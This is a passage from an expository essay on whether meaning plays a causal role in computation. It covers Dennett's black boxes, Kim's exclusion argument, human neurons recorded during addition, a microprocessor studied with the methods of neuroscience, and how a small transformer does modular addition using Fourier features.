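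Another contributor thought the builder's choices were the whole explanation. The last domino falls because 7 is prime, but only because someone arranged the dominoes so that the last one would fall when the number was prime. This is right about the arrangement. Without the builder there would be no loops, and a different arrangement could have made the same domino fall when the number was even.

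But citing the builder doesn't explain why a row of 641 leaves the stretch standing while a row of 649 knocks it down, since the builder, the builder's intentions and the network are the same in both cases. The builder may not even know whether 641 is prime, and may have built the network to find out. If a landslide left an identical network on a hillside, the domino would stay up for the same reason. The network, like the electronic adder, has only borrowed meaning, so the builder's purpose matters more to whether it is *testing* for primes, and therefore to whether a jammed spring would make it give a wrong answer.

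### Two black boxes

In a fable by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, meaning itself seems to be part of the explanation. He improvised the first version in response to a talk by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim at Harvard in November 1990. In *Two Black Boxes* (Dennett, 1992), an insulated copper wire connects two large boxes. Box A has two buttons, *a* and *b*, and box B has a red light, a green light and an amber light. Whenever scientists press *a*, the red light flashes, and whenever they press *b*, the green light flashes. The amber light never seems to flash. The results are the same over billions of trials, and the lights stop flashing when the scientists cut the wire. They expect the wire to carry a simple signal, such as a low voltage for *a* and a high voltage for *b*. Instead, every press sends a different string of 10,000 bits.

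They open box B and find an ordinary computer with a huge program and a huge database. They can follow any string through billions of operations until the computer produces a 1, which turns on the red light, or a 0, which turns on the green. In their tests, the same string always produces the same colour, though usually by different steps, because the program stores each input, which changes its memory. If they alter a string, even by one bit, the amber light almost always comes on, as it does for nearly all random strings.

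The scientists can't find anything the red strings have in common. To find out what colour a new string produces, they have to run it through box B or work through box B's program by hand. Box A doesn't help, because it contains a different make of computer with a different program, which uses a clock so that it almost never sends the same string twice. About once in a billion presses, *a* produces green or *b* produces red.

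Then the builders, Al and Bo, arrive and explain the boxes. Each had spent years on an expert system, a program that stores facts and draws conclusions from them, and had grown bored with it, so they turned their two systems into a toy. Button *a* makes Al's program select a statement it has stored or inferred as true, translate it into English and send it in ASCII, a standard code for characters. Button *b* makes it send a falsehood. Bo's program translates the sentence into its own language, Swedish Lisp, and checks it against its own database. A red light means true, green means false, and amber means that the string wasn't a well-formed English sentence. With this explanation, anyone can write a string that turns on the red light, for instance by encoding "Three times four is two less than two times seven", or the green light, by encoding "Nine is less than eight".

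Dennett admits that redness isn't exactly truth, because some English truths are too long to send and researchers have disproved some of the "facts" that Al and Bo put in. Redness is closer to being a fairly short English sentence that box B "believes". It also isn't quite a property of the string alone, since philosophers in the fable write a sentence that is true the first hundred times box B receives it and false after that.

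In a postscript, Dennett concedes that some "godforsaken and utterly inscrutable" syntactic property also picks out the red strings. There must be one, because both computers respond only to the form of what they receive. He claims that only a semantic description specifies the red strings compactly, explains why they turn the light red, and lets people produce new ones. He thinks it would make no important difference if Al and Bo had been hiding in the boxes and working the lights themselves, because a brain also responds only to form.

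### How much the semantic description adds

The program in box B does provide a syntactic test for redness, but it is enormous, and reading it wouldn't help anyone write a red string. Listing the strings is also impractical, because there are about 2 × 10³⁰¹⁰ strings of 10,000 bits.

One weakness in Dennett's claim is that "true sentence of English" is short partly because English speakers already know so much. A scientist who knew no English, and had never heard of whales or New York, would have to learn a large part of what is in the databases before she could use that description. So a description's compactness depends on who is using it. But many useful scientific terms have this limitation, such as "enzyme," which takes a year of chemistry to understand.

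The agreement between the boxes is better evidence for Dennett. A trace of both computers explains any single run, but it doesn't explain why two programs with different designs and different internal languages keep agreeing about new sentences. They agree because their databases describe the same world. This also predicts that they will disagree on subjects that Al or Bo got wrong. A mechanist could answer that the agreement has an ordinary cause, since Al and Bo probably copied from similar reference books. But if those books differ in wording and layout, the simplest description of what they have in common is that they are about the same things.

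For addition, the semantic description has much less of an advantage. If box A sent only equations, such as 68 + 57 = 125, the schoolroom rules for marks would be enough to sort the red strings from the green ones and to write new red strings. A syntactic description would then be both compact and good for producing new cases. The mathematician Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929 that a mechanical procedure can decide the truth of any statement about whole numbers that uses only addition, equality and logical terms such as "all" and "not". Later work by Kurt Gödel and Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can decide all such statements if they can also use multiplication. Addition is therefore a hard case for a theorist who wants to show that meaning is indispensable. However, the rules for marks don't explain why the equations they approve also come out right for someone who pushes two heaps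 of coins together and counts them.

Dennett also says in his postscript that his conclusions hold outside semantics. It would be very hard to specify in physical terms what all red objects have in common, or what all the sounds that people hear as an English "r" have in common. The fable therefore supports descriptions above the physical level in general, and truth is only one example.

### Putnam's peg and Fodor's special sciences

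Putnam gave a well-known argument for such descriptions in 1975, using an example that doesn't involve meaning. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch high. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch on each side passes through the square hole but not the round one. Someone with unlimited computing power could calculate this from the position and speed of every particle, but Putnam thought the calculation would be a terrible explanation or no explanation at all. The good explanation is that the board and peg are rigid and the peg, which is about 1.33 inches across the diagonal of a face, is too wide for the round hole. That explanation works for wood, steel or any other rigid material.

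The philosopher Elliott Sober objected that the calculation does explain what happened, only in more detail than most people want, and that whether we prefer generality to detail depends on our interests. He seems right that the calculation explains something. But it describes one peg. Anyone who wants to make another needs to know which changes to the peg would have made a difference, and the calculation doesn't show that by itself.

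In *Special Sciences* (1974), Fodor applied similar reasoning to whole sciences. His example is Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. People have paid with strings of shell beads, banknotes and cheques. Every payment is a physical event, but the payments have no interesting physical property in common, so no law of physics corresponds to Gresham's. Fodor thought psychology was like economics in this way, and the argument applies equally well to addition, since the same sum can be done with wheels, wires or pencil marks.

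Kim replied in 1992 with the example of jade. The word covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so we learn nothing about nephrite by testing jadeite. Likewise, if the physical realizers of a psychological state have nothing in common, it is unclear why one law should hold for all of them. One can reply that adding machines, whatever their materials, have states that combine according to the same rule for columns and carries, and that people kept the machines that did this and threw out the rest. It is less obvious what the reply would be for a brain.

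### Kim's exclusion argument

Philosophers once asked how an immaterial mind could move a physical body. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation*, most of them no longer believe in immaterial minds, and the question is now how something mental can cause what it does *because* of its mental properties. Kim argued that it can't unless mental properties are physical properties. Suppose a woman thinks of 68 + 57 and then thinks of 125.

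1. Assume that her thought of 68 + 57 causes her thought of 125.
2. The thought of 125 supervenes on a state of her brain at that moment. Given that brain state, she would have had the thought whatever happened earlier. So the first thought can cause the second only by causing the brain state that underlies it.
3. The first thought also supervenes on a brain state.
4. If a physical event has a cause, it has a sufficient physical cause. Here the earlier brain state is sufficient for the later one.
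5. The thought isn't the same property as the brain state, since a creature with a different kind of brain could have the same thought.
6. One event doesn't have two separate sufficient causes, except in unusual cases, as when two assassins shoot someone at the same moment. Ordinary thinking isn't like that.
7. So the earlier brain state causes the later one, and the thought of 68 + 57 causes nothing.

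*Kim on Causal Exclusion* quotes a 1989 passage in which Kim gives the basic idea that a full and sufficient cause "appears to exclude other independent purported causes".

Kim believed that thoughts have effects, and he wanted to give up the fifth step. He held that if we define a thought by its causal role, then having the thought on a given occasion is just being in the physical state that plays that role, so there is no second cause to exclude. He made an exception for how experiences feel. Adding seems well suited to this account, at least if a causal role can settle which function someone is computing.

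A common objection to Kim's argument is that it proves too much. A voltage depends on the arrangement of electrons, so perhaps voltages cause nothing either, and neither does anything else above the most basic level of physics. Kim answered that a whole can have causal powers that its parts lack, and that his argument is about two properties of the same thing. His answer depends on the difference between levels of parts and levels of description. It allows the voltage on a wire to cause things even though the voltage depends on electrons. But "is at 5 volts" and "stands for 1" both describe the same wire, which is the kind of case his argument is about.

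### Replies to Kim

In 1992, the philosopher Stephen Yablo challenged the idea that the two properties compete. He imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make her peck, but that doesn't rule out its redness as a cause, because being scarlet is one way of being red. Its redness is also the better answer to what caused the peck, since she would have pecked at a crimson triangle too. Yablo argued that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with enough detail to bring the effect about and no more.

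In the four-bit adder, 14 different input patterns produce the output pattern low, high, high, low, high, so the proportional cause of that output is that the input was one of those 14. They are exactly the pairs of numbers that add up to 13 if high means 1, and exactly the pairs that add up to 17 if low means 1. The set of patterns is the same either way, so proportionality gives no reason to prefer one labelling. It is a good defence of abstract causes, but it doesn't show that what the patterns stand for is a cause.

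According to the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist theory, one thing causes another, roughly, if changing the first by a suitable intervention would change the second. If the woman had thought of 68 + 58, she would have answered 126, so on this view her thought caused her answer. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses the same idea in its account of what artificial neural networks compute.

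The philosopher Michael Baumgartner objected that a suitable intervention has to reach the effect only through the supposed cause. Nobody can change the woman's thought without changing her brain, and the change in her brain would affect her answer by itself. Woodward replied that this requirement makes sense for separate things. To find out whether a barometer causes storms, we should move its needle without changing the air pressure. But he thought the requirement makes no sense for a thought and the brain state it supervenes on, because no possible experiment could separate them. *Exclusion Excluded* describes its subject as the debate over whether interventionists are entitled to this kind of answer. Woodward's reply seems reasonable as an account of how scientists find causes, but it won't persuade someone who thinks, as Kim did, that a cause has to *produce* its effect.

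Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit conceded more to Kim. When boiling water cracks a sealed flask, particular molecules break the bonds in the glass. The temperature makes it almost certain that some molecules will hit the glass hard enough, though it doesn't hit anything itself. They said that the temperature "programs for" the crack, and called this a program explanation. It fits the dominoes very well, because a prime number of dominoes in the row ensures that no sequence of falls reaches the divisor stretch. In the fable, the truth of a sentence makes it very likely that some route through the billions of operations in box B will end in a 1. The drawback is that only the lowest-level properties cause anything, so nearly every explanation outside fundamental physics, including one that mentions voltages, may turn out to be a program explanation.

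While these replies defend high-level properties in general, Rescorla specifically defends content. In *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation* (2012), he uses an interventionist theory to argue that content is causally relevant, and rejects the common view that digital computation manipulates symbols by their form alone. In the 3:16 interview *Bayesian Models*, he calls it an ungrounded dogma that computation is sensitive to syntax but not to semantics.

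The adder shows both the appeal and the difficulty of Rescorla's approach. Changing the first input from 6 to 7 while leaving the second at 7 changes the output from 13 to 14, so changing the number represented changes the result. But this intervention also changes a voltage, whereas relabelling the wires changes the numbers without changing any voltage. Interventions therefore give opposite results depending on whether relabelling counts as changing content. The approach looks more promising for brains, if brain states have meanings that nobody can reassign in this way.

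In *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, Harbecke and Shagrir (2026) accept for the sake of argument that computation is insensitive to content, but deny that this makes content causally irrelevant. They point out that one physical state can realize several formal structures at once, as Shagrir's three-level gates do. If content determines which of these structures matters for what a person does, it could be relevant even though no step in any of them responds to it. A critic can say that content only helps us choose a description, while the voltages cause the same movements whichever one we choose. Harbecke and Shagrir take no position on how higher-level causes are related to physical ones, so even if they are right, Kim's argument needs a separate answer.

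## Human neurons active during addition, and the same methods tried on a chip

If any physical states have original meaning, brain states are good candidates, because nobody assigned meanings to neurons. Engineers assign the meanings of an adder's wires and can change them at will. Recordings from single human neurons are rare, though, because researchers can usually make them only in patients who already need brain electrodes for medical reasons.

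*Neuronal codes for arithmetic rule processing in the human brain* (Kutter, Boström and colleagues, 2022) reports recordings from nine people with epilepsy that drugs had not controlled. Surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began, and chose their positions only for medical reasons. Fine wires at the electrode tips picked up the pulses of 585 single cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region on the inner side of the brain that includes the hippocampus and contributes to memory.

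Each session had 320 problems. A number from 1 to 5 appeared on a laptop screen for half a second, then an instruction to add or subtract, then a second number from 0 to 5, with a pause of 0.8 seconds after each. The patient then touched the answer. Half the problems showed the numbers as dots and half as numerals. The instruction was either a sign (+ or −) or a German word ("und" or "weniger"). The patients got 98.5% of the answers right.

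In the pause after the instruction, 35 of the 585 cells (6%) fired at different rates depending on whether the patient had to add or subtract. About 1% would have passed the statistical test by chance. For 31 of the 35, firing didn't depend significantly on anything else the researchers tested, including whether the instruction was a word or a sign. When the second number appeared, the proportion of such cells fell to chance level.

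The researchers also trained decoders, programs that learn to classify a trial as addition or subtraction from the firing rates of a group of cells. They tested each decoder on new trials, where guessing would be right half the time. In a harder test, they trained decoders on trials with words and tested them on trials with signs, and vice versa.

| Region | Cells | Correct on new trials (add, subtract) | Correct on the other notation (add, subtract) |
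|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 199 | 74%, 73% | 73%, 69% |
| Parahippocampal cortex | 126 | 65%, 68% | 57%, 64% |
| Entorhinal cortex | 107 | 65%, 61% | Failed |
| Amygdala | 153 | 58%, 63% | Failed |

In the hippocampus, the code was stable. A decoder trained on the pause after the instruction still worked while the second number was on the screen and during the pause that followed. In the neighboring parahippocampal cortex, different cells carried the information at different times, so a decoder worked only for the moment it was trained on. The University of Bonn compared this to a calculator whose plus key keeps moving. Kutter and colleagues suggested that the parahippocampal cortex may briefly store the instruction while the hippocampus does the calculation, but they based this on other studies of memory and didn't test it.

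### What "codes for addition" means

The paper describes these patterns as abstract codes for addition and subtraction. The phrase is justified because the firing of a group of cells depends on whether the patient has to add or subtract, even when words replace the signs. The cells therefore can't be responding only to the shape of a plus sign.

This doesn't show that the cells add, because single cells distinguished the two instructions most often before the second number appeared, when there was nothing yet to add. At that point they could only have been signaling the instruction or something that goes with it, such as the expected size of the answer. A patient who sees 3 and then a plus sign can expect a larger answer than one who sees 3 and then a minus sign, and a cell that responded to that expectation would look like an addition cell.

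Later in the trial, the second number was another clue to whether the problem was addition or subtraction. No answer could be below zero, so the second number in a subtraction was never larger than the first. If the second numbers were otherwise random, guessing "subtraction" for 0, 1 or 2 and "addition" for anything larger would be right about 62% of the time. Some cells responded to the second number, so a decoder trained late in the trial could have used their activity. This can't fully explain the decoding in the hippocampus, where decoders trained before the second number appeared still worked afterward.

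The patients may not have calculated much either. Every addition in the Bonn study used single digits, and Nieder, one of the study's leaders, reports in his review *The Calculating Brain* (2025) that adults answer about 70–90% of simple single-digit additions from memory, although researchers disagree about the very smallest sums. A cell that fired after "+" could have been helping to recall a memorized sum, which is a different process from passing a carry along a row of gates.

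Decoding also shows only that an experimenter can extract the information. Each region's decoder combined cells from different patients, so it used signals that no single brain contains. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) says of similar work on vision that scientists can decode the activity and that later brain areas "presumably" do so too. The claim that later areas decode the activity of the addition cells still needs evidence.

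If the brain uses certain cells to follow an instruction, those cells should fire differently when the person follows the wrong one. The patients made too few mistakes to test this, but monkeys make more. Nieder describes experiments in which monkeys saw some dots, then a cue telling them to choose a display with either more dots or fewer. About a fifth of the cells recorded in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, responded more strongly to one of the two rules. When a monkey chose wrongly, those cells responded less to that rule than usual. This connects the cells to behaviour, though a lapse of attention could have caused both the weak firing and the mistake.

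An intervention would be better evidence. In 1990, Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome stimulated cells in monkeys' visual cortex that responded most strongly to a certain direction of motion, and the monkeys more often reported seeing motion in that direction. The equivalent here would be to stimulate the addition cells after a minus sign and see whether the patient adds. Nobody has reported doing this, though Kutter and colleagues call for experiments of this general kind. Surgeons have interrupted patients' counting and calculation by stimulating parts of the parietal and frontal lobes. This shows that those areas matter, but gives little evidence about what any cell there represents.

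### Numbers, or how many things there are

*Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers* (Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues, 2018) had already reported how the same 585 cells responded to the first number in each problem. About 16% were tuned to a particular number of dots. A cell that preferred three dots fired most for three, less for two or four, and least for one or five, whatever the size and arrangement of the dots. Only 3% were tuned to numerals, and six cells were tuned to both. Decoders identified which of the five numbers the patient had seen in 65.6% of trials with dots and 38.8% of trials with numerals, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

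Nieder and others had earlier found such "number neurons" in monkeys and crows. These neurons respond to the number of items, whether the items appear together or one after another. Researchers have found them even in monkeys trained only to distinguish the colours of dots, so the neurons don't depend on training with numbers.

"Fires most for three dots" is still a mechanistic description, since "three" only describes what makes the cell fire. Saying that the cell *represents* three claims more, and it doesn't specify which sense of "three" is meant. A cell that responds to three dots but not to the numeral 3 seems more tied to the quantity of things in view than to the abstract number. A cell that responds only to the numeral might just be responding to a familiar shape. If a cell that fires most for the numeral 5 also responded more to 4 than to 1, that would suggest it responds to number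 rather than shape, since 4 doesn't obviously look more like 5 than 1 does. The numeral cells showed this pattern only weakly.

These recordings give little support to the idea of cells that represent a number regardless of notation, at least in the medial temporal lobe. Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues (2024) later found a similar division for zero. They recorded human cells that responded to an empty set of dots or to the numeral 0, and activity for the empty set was distinct from activity for other small numbers.

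Other recent studies have looked at arithmetic operations. *Recruitment of the premotor cortex during arithmetic operations by the monkey* (2024) describes recordings from 539 cells in an area that helps prepare movements. Some were active before the monkeys added and others before they subtracted. Because the area helps prepare movements, experimenters have to vary the movement separately from the operation to tell which one a cell is responding to. *Temporal order of activations and interactions during arithmetic calculations* (2026) covers 20 patients who worked through problems such as 8 − 3 + 2 = 6 and said whether the answer was right. The electrodes in that study recorded the combined signals of many cells, which can show the order in which regions become active but not what single cells do.

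In *Human brain representations of internally generated outcomes of approximate calculation*, Czajko, Vignaud and Eger (2024) used a powerful brain scanner to study people as they multiplied and divided quantities of dots. They separated activity related to the answer from activity related to the numbers people saw. According to Nieder, they found signs of the answer in the angular gyrus, towards the back of the brain, and in part of the prefrontal cortex. Both Nieder and Czajko and colleagues say that nobody knows how the brain gets from the given quantities to the result. Researchers have found activity related to the inputs, the instruction and the answer, but not to the steps in between.

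### Arithmetic after brain damage

Brain damage can take away a person's ability to do arithmetic and leave other abilities largely intact. Doctors have known about this condition, called acalculia, since 1908. In primary acalculia, a person can no longer understand numbers or do basic operations. In secondary acalculia, the trouble with arithmetic comes from a more general problem, such as poor memory or attention.

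Arithmetic can also break down in parts. Nieder describes a patient with dementia who still knew addition, subtraction and multiplication facts but had severe difficulty with sums of several digits. Another patient could no longer recall simple products such as 4 × 9, but worked that one out as 9 × 2 + 9 × 2 = 36. A third, after surgery for a tumour in the left parietal lobe, could still solve some simple problems but couldn't answer "If 13 + 9 is 22, what is 9 + 13?" Some patients lose multiplication but keep subtraction, and others show the reverse, so a difference in difficulty alone can't explain the losses.

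The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene accounted for many of these cases in the 1990s with his triple-code model, which says that the brain represents numbers in three formats:

- an approximate sense of quantity, which depends on the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe on each side of the brain
- number words, which people use for facts they have learned by heart, such as multiplication tables
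- the visual form of written digits

On this model, damage to language areas should affect multiplication most, and damage to the intraparietal sulcus should affect subtraction most, because people more often work out subtractions. Nieder reports one patient with each pattern, but other patients don't fit the model. The location of the formats is also disputed. *Impaired Arithmetic Fact Retrieval in an Adult with Developmental Dyscalculia* links the left angular gyrus to number words, while Nieder's summary of the model puts written digits there too. Recordings from inside patients' brains have since shown that the angular gyrus becomes less active during arithmetic, so it may not store arithmetic facts.

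Dehaene's model identifies parts of the brain partly by what they represent. This has been useful because it suggests which abilities should disappear together. But when a patient loses one ability and keeps others, it would be a mistake to infer that the damaged tissue contains whatever was lost. Researchers have tested that kind of inference on a chip.

### A microprocessor in place of a brain

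In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and from this built a simulation that gives the state of every transistor and wire at every moment. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulation and treated the games as three kinds of behaviour.

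Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. This often involves sending numerals from its registers (small stores) to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains an adder for eight-bit numerals, built partly from one-bit adders, which are made of gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard analyses would lead to a description like this.

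The researchers first analyzed the chip's wiring. A program sorted the transistors by their connections into several "types", including one that stores states and one that controls access to certain registers. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups didn't show how the chip processes information.

In the lesion study, the researchers disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for just one. Those 186 do simple jobs, such as helping to add two bits, that one game happened to need while it was starting up, so it would be careless to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". Damage to the chip can therefore cause selective losses like those of the patients, although no part of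 the chip is specialized for a particular game.

They also counted each time a transistor switched on as a "spike" and compared the spikes with the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, with curves like those of neurons. None of the five they show has a direct role in setting brightness. Their tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game.

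Other methods did slightly better. Granger causality tests whether activity in one area helps predict later activity in another. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, a register that holds results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which closely followed the chip's clock or its switching between reading and writing memory. The chip uses these signals, but finding them explains little about how it computes.

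None of the analyses found the adder. Jonas and Kording write that they could have looked for adders if they had known the chip contained them. They think someone who understood binary and could control the inputs to one part of the chip might find an adder.

This supports the view that numbers help people discover how a machine works, but it doesn't show that the finished explanation has to include them. An investigator could search for groups of transistors whose voltages follow the full adder's table of highs and lows. Describing this search requires only voltages, though it is hard to see why anyone would choose that pattern without knowing about addition.

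Cao and Yamins hold that an explanatory model should describe the causal relationships in a system and be intelligible enough for a person to reason with. The simulation meets the first requirement extremely well, since it runs the games, but a person can't reason with it until someone groups the transistors into larger parts.

### Is the chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording discuss several differences between chips and brains. Neurons are noisy, work in parallel on a huge scale and have far more inputs than transistors do. Brains evolved, and they can reorganize after damage. The two researchers argue that most of these differences make the chip easier to study, since it is smaller, more regular and completely open to experiment. That is a good reply about noise and size, but it is less convincing about redundancy, because a method that averages over many similar cells may work better on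 a brain than on a chip where every transistor has its own function.

The choice of games is a more serious problem. A game uses most of the chip at once, and the simulation ran for only ten seconds per game with nobody playing. Kutter and colleagues kept the arithmetic problems alike and changed the instruction. If someone had made the chip add thousands of pairs of numbers and then subtract them, the arithmetic unit would probably have been much easier to find. Jonas and Kording accept that isolating one operation would have made their lesions more informative, but say this is extremely difficult to do with a brain.

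The chip is also a general-purpose machine. It plays Donkey Kong by running a program stored elsewhere, so its transistors are a poor place to look for the game. Brain circuits may be more specialized, in which case tuning and damage would be better guides to their function. Nobody knows how specialized the circuits for arithmetic are, and schools haven't taught written arithmetic long enough for evolution to have produced circuits specialized for it.

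These objections limit what the study shows about neuroscience as a whole, but the brightness transistors are still a clear counterexample to inferring function from tuning alone. An addition cell could likewise fire differently on addition trials for reasons unrelated to working out sums.

### Whether neuroscientists observe representations

If experimenters showed that the brain uses these cells to follow the instruction to add, would they have discovered a representation, or just a cause that they find convenient to describe as one? In a 2018 paper, Eric Thomson and Gualtiero Piccinini argued that representations are as real as neurons, and that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate them in the laboratory. They rejected the common assumption that representations are things theorists posit to explain behaviour. On their view, representations include neural activity that tracks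 something present, preserves information about something no longer present, or directs movement.

The addition cells may be of the second kind, since they fire after the plus sign has disappeared. They qualify if their firing also guides what the patient does next. If representing is a causal role, as pumping blood is, researchers can observe it by checking what produces the activity and what the activity does. A critic can object that an electrode records only voltages, so the researchers observe only the vehicle. But we also say that a biologist observes a heart pumping blood, although being a pump depends on more than the muscle's movement.

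The philosopher William Bechtel reaches a similar conclusion from James Watt's governor for steam engines. The engine turns a spindle with weights on hinged arms. When it runs too fast, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. The philosopher Tim van Gelder pointed out that an equation relating the angle of the arms to the engine's speed describes all this without mentioning representation. Bechtel replied that the equation doesn't explain why Watt put the arms there. Watt needed something that varied with the engine's speed and could move a valve, so the arms stand in for the speed.

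Egan, who treats this sort of content as a gloss, can answer that the arms would move the same way if something other than an engine turned the spindle. Bechtel appeals to how scientists work. After John O'Keefe found cells in the rat hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular place, researchers changed the surroundings to see what their firing depended on. They also found that the cells for a path fire in sequence before and after the rat runs along it. Bechtel argues that these researchers were testing whether the cells work as a map, not just commenting on a mechanism they had already described.

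The sequences are better evidence for representation than ordinary tuning is, because the rat isn't moving along the path when they occur. Any explanation of why those cells fire in that order has to mention the path at some point. But the path could still be only a past cause, since running along it may strengthen the connections between cells that fire one after another. Bechtel would have a stronger case if experiments showed that the rat uses the sequence to choose where to go, and that it goes wrong when the sequence doesn't match the path. The activity could then be incorrect as well as unusual, at least if its biological function is to guide the rat along paths that exist.

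### Stich's psychology without content

The philosopher Stephen Stich argued in detail for leaving content out of psychology in his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*. His "syntactic theory of the mind" treats mental states like sentences in a language that nobody has interpreted. Psychologists using this theory would describe which states follow from which, and how they connect to the senses and to behaviour, but not what they mean. They could explain how someone gets from seeing "68 + 57" to saying "125" by giving the form of each state along the way.

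One of Stich's arguments concerns Mrs T, an elderly woman who was losing her memory. She would still say that President McKinley had been assassinated, but she could no longer say what an assassination was or whether McKinley was dead. Almost everyone Stich asked said she no longer believed that he had been assassinated, but it is unclear when in her decline she lost the belief. Stich argued that we decide what people believe partly by how similar they are to us, and similarity comes in degrees. A science that describes people by what they believe will therefore have trouble with young children, people from very different cultures and people with brain damage. A syntactic theory can describe which of Mrs T's states remain and what they still lead to.

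The patient who couldn't get from 13 + 9 to 9 + 13 raises the same difficulty. It isn't clear whether the patient still understands "plus" as addition. A psychologist can still record which problems the patient answers and which steps no longer happen, which is probably what a therapist needs to know. But the therapist also has to know which answers are correct, and a list of the patient's states and their effects doesn't include that.

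Stich also argued that meaning depends partly on a person's history and surroundings, while behaviour depends on the person's current internal state. An exact copy of someone, made a moment ago, would answer 125 as readily as the original. This restates Fodor's formality condition, but Fodor kept content in psychology and Stich concluded that it has no explanatory role there.

Pylyshyn objected that a theory without content misses generalizations. Someone who sees a car crash, runs to a phone and dials 9 and then 1 will almost certainly dial 1 next. We can predict this because we know the person wants to call for help, and we would predict the same if the person had heard about the crash from a passer-by. Stich replied that these routes could lead to one internal state, which a syntactic theory could identify by its form. The same reply would work for arithmetic if seeing three dots and reading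 the numeral 3 led to a common state. In the medial temporal lobe, though, only six of 585 cells responded selectively to both formats. The common state may be elsewhere in the brain, but until someone finds it, "people who are given three and two answer five" is easier to state in terms of numbers than in terms of neurons.

Stich's theory also needs a way to tell when two brain states have the same form. In the parahippocampal cortex, the activity that follows an instruction to add changes so much from moment to moment that a decoder trained on one part of the trial fails on the next. Kutter and colleagues treat the patterns as a single code because they all occur on addition trials. Stich could group them by their causes and effects, without saying that they mean "add", but so far researchers have traced only the causes.

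## A small network that learned modular addition

Researchers know the steps by which a calculator adds because engineers designed them, but they can't yet trace the steps in a brain. Nobody designed the steps that some artificial neural networks use to add, but anyone with a copy of such a network can read and change every weight and activation. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one such network does modular addition, and researchers have argued about the details since.

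The task was addition modulo 113, in which 100 + 50 = 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. The network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind language models. Its input was three tokens: two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign. It turned each token into a list of 128 values, called an embedding. Four "attention heads" copied information from the two numbers to the position of the equals sign, and 512 neurons processed it there. A final step scored each of the 113 possible answers, and the network's answer was the one with the highest score. Nothing about the tokens showed which numbers they stood for, so before training, the token for 37 was no more like the token for 38 than like the token for 90.

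There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, making 40,000 passes through this training set. The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Before the jump, the network was a real example of something like Kripke's quus, since it agreed with addition on the sums it was trained on and mostly disagreed elsewhere. A sceptic can dispute less about the finished network, because modular addition has a finite table and a computer can check all of it in moments. If everyone agrees on what the tokens stand for, no untested sums remain where the network might differ from addition.

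### Adding by turning

On a clock face, adding 3 hours to 10 o'clock means turning the hour hand a quarter of the way round, to 1. Nanda and colleagues found that their network also places numbers on circles and adds their angles. It uses five circles, with frequencies *k* of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On each circle, going from one number to the next means moving *k*/113 of a full turn. These positions on circles are Fourier features.

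The network stores each position as two coordinates. On the circle with frequency *k*, the number *a* has the coordinates cos(2π*ka*/113) and sin(2π*ka*/113). When *k* is 14, the number 100 is 1,400/113 turns from zero, which is 12 full turns plus 44/113 of a turn, so it sits at about 140°. The number 50 is 6 full turns plus 22/113 of a turn from zero, so it sits at about 70°. The coordinates are (−0.768, 0.640) for 100 and (0.341, 0.940) for 50.

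The angles add up to 210°, but the network has only the coordinates. Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the combined angle:

- cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*
- sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

The first gives (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) = −0.86, and the second gives (0.640 × 0.341) + (−0.768 × 0.940) = −0.50. Those are the coordinates of 210°. The number 37 sits at the same angle on this circle, because 14 × 37 = 518, and 518/113 is 4 full turns plus 66/113 of a turn. A full turn returns to the same point, so the network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113.

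The final step compares the result with every possible answer *c*. It uses a third identity, cos(*x* − *z*) = cos *x* cos *z* + sin *x* sin *z*, which requires only multiplying the two coordinates by fixed weights and adding. The score for *c* is a weighted sum, over the five frequencies, of the terms

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113).

If *c* is the right answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is either 0 or 113. Every term is then the cosine of a whole number of turns, which is 1, the largest value a cosine can have. If *c* is wrong, no term reaches 1, because 113 is prime and so can't divide *k*(*a* + *b* − *c*). For 100 + 50, with equal weights to keep the example simple, the terms for three possible answers are:

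| Frequency | Answer 37 | Answer 38 | Answer 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5 | −2.0 | 2.6 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are 21 and 53, which tie. A single circle would leave a much smaller margin. On the circle with frequency 14, the numbers next to 37 are 29 and 45, and each scores 0.998.

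### Testing the explanation

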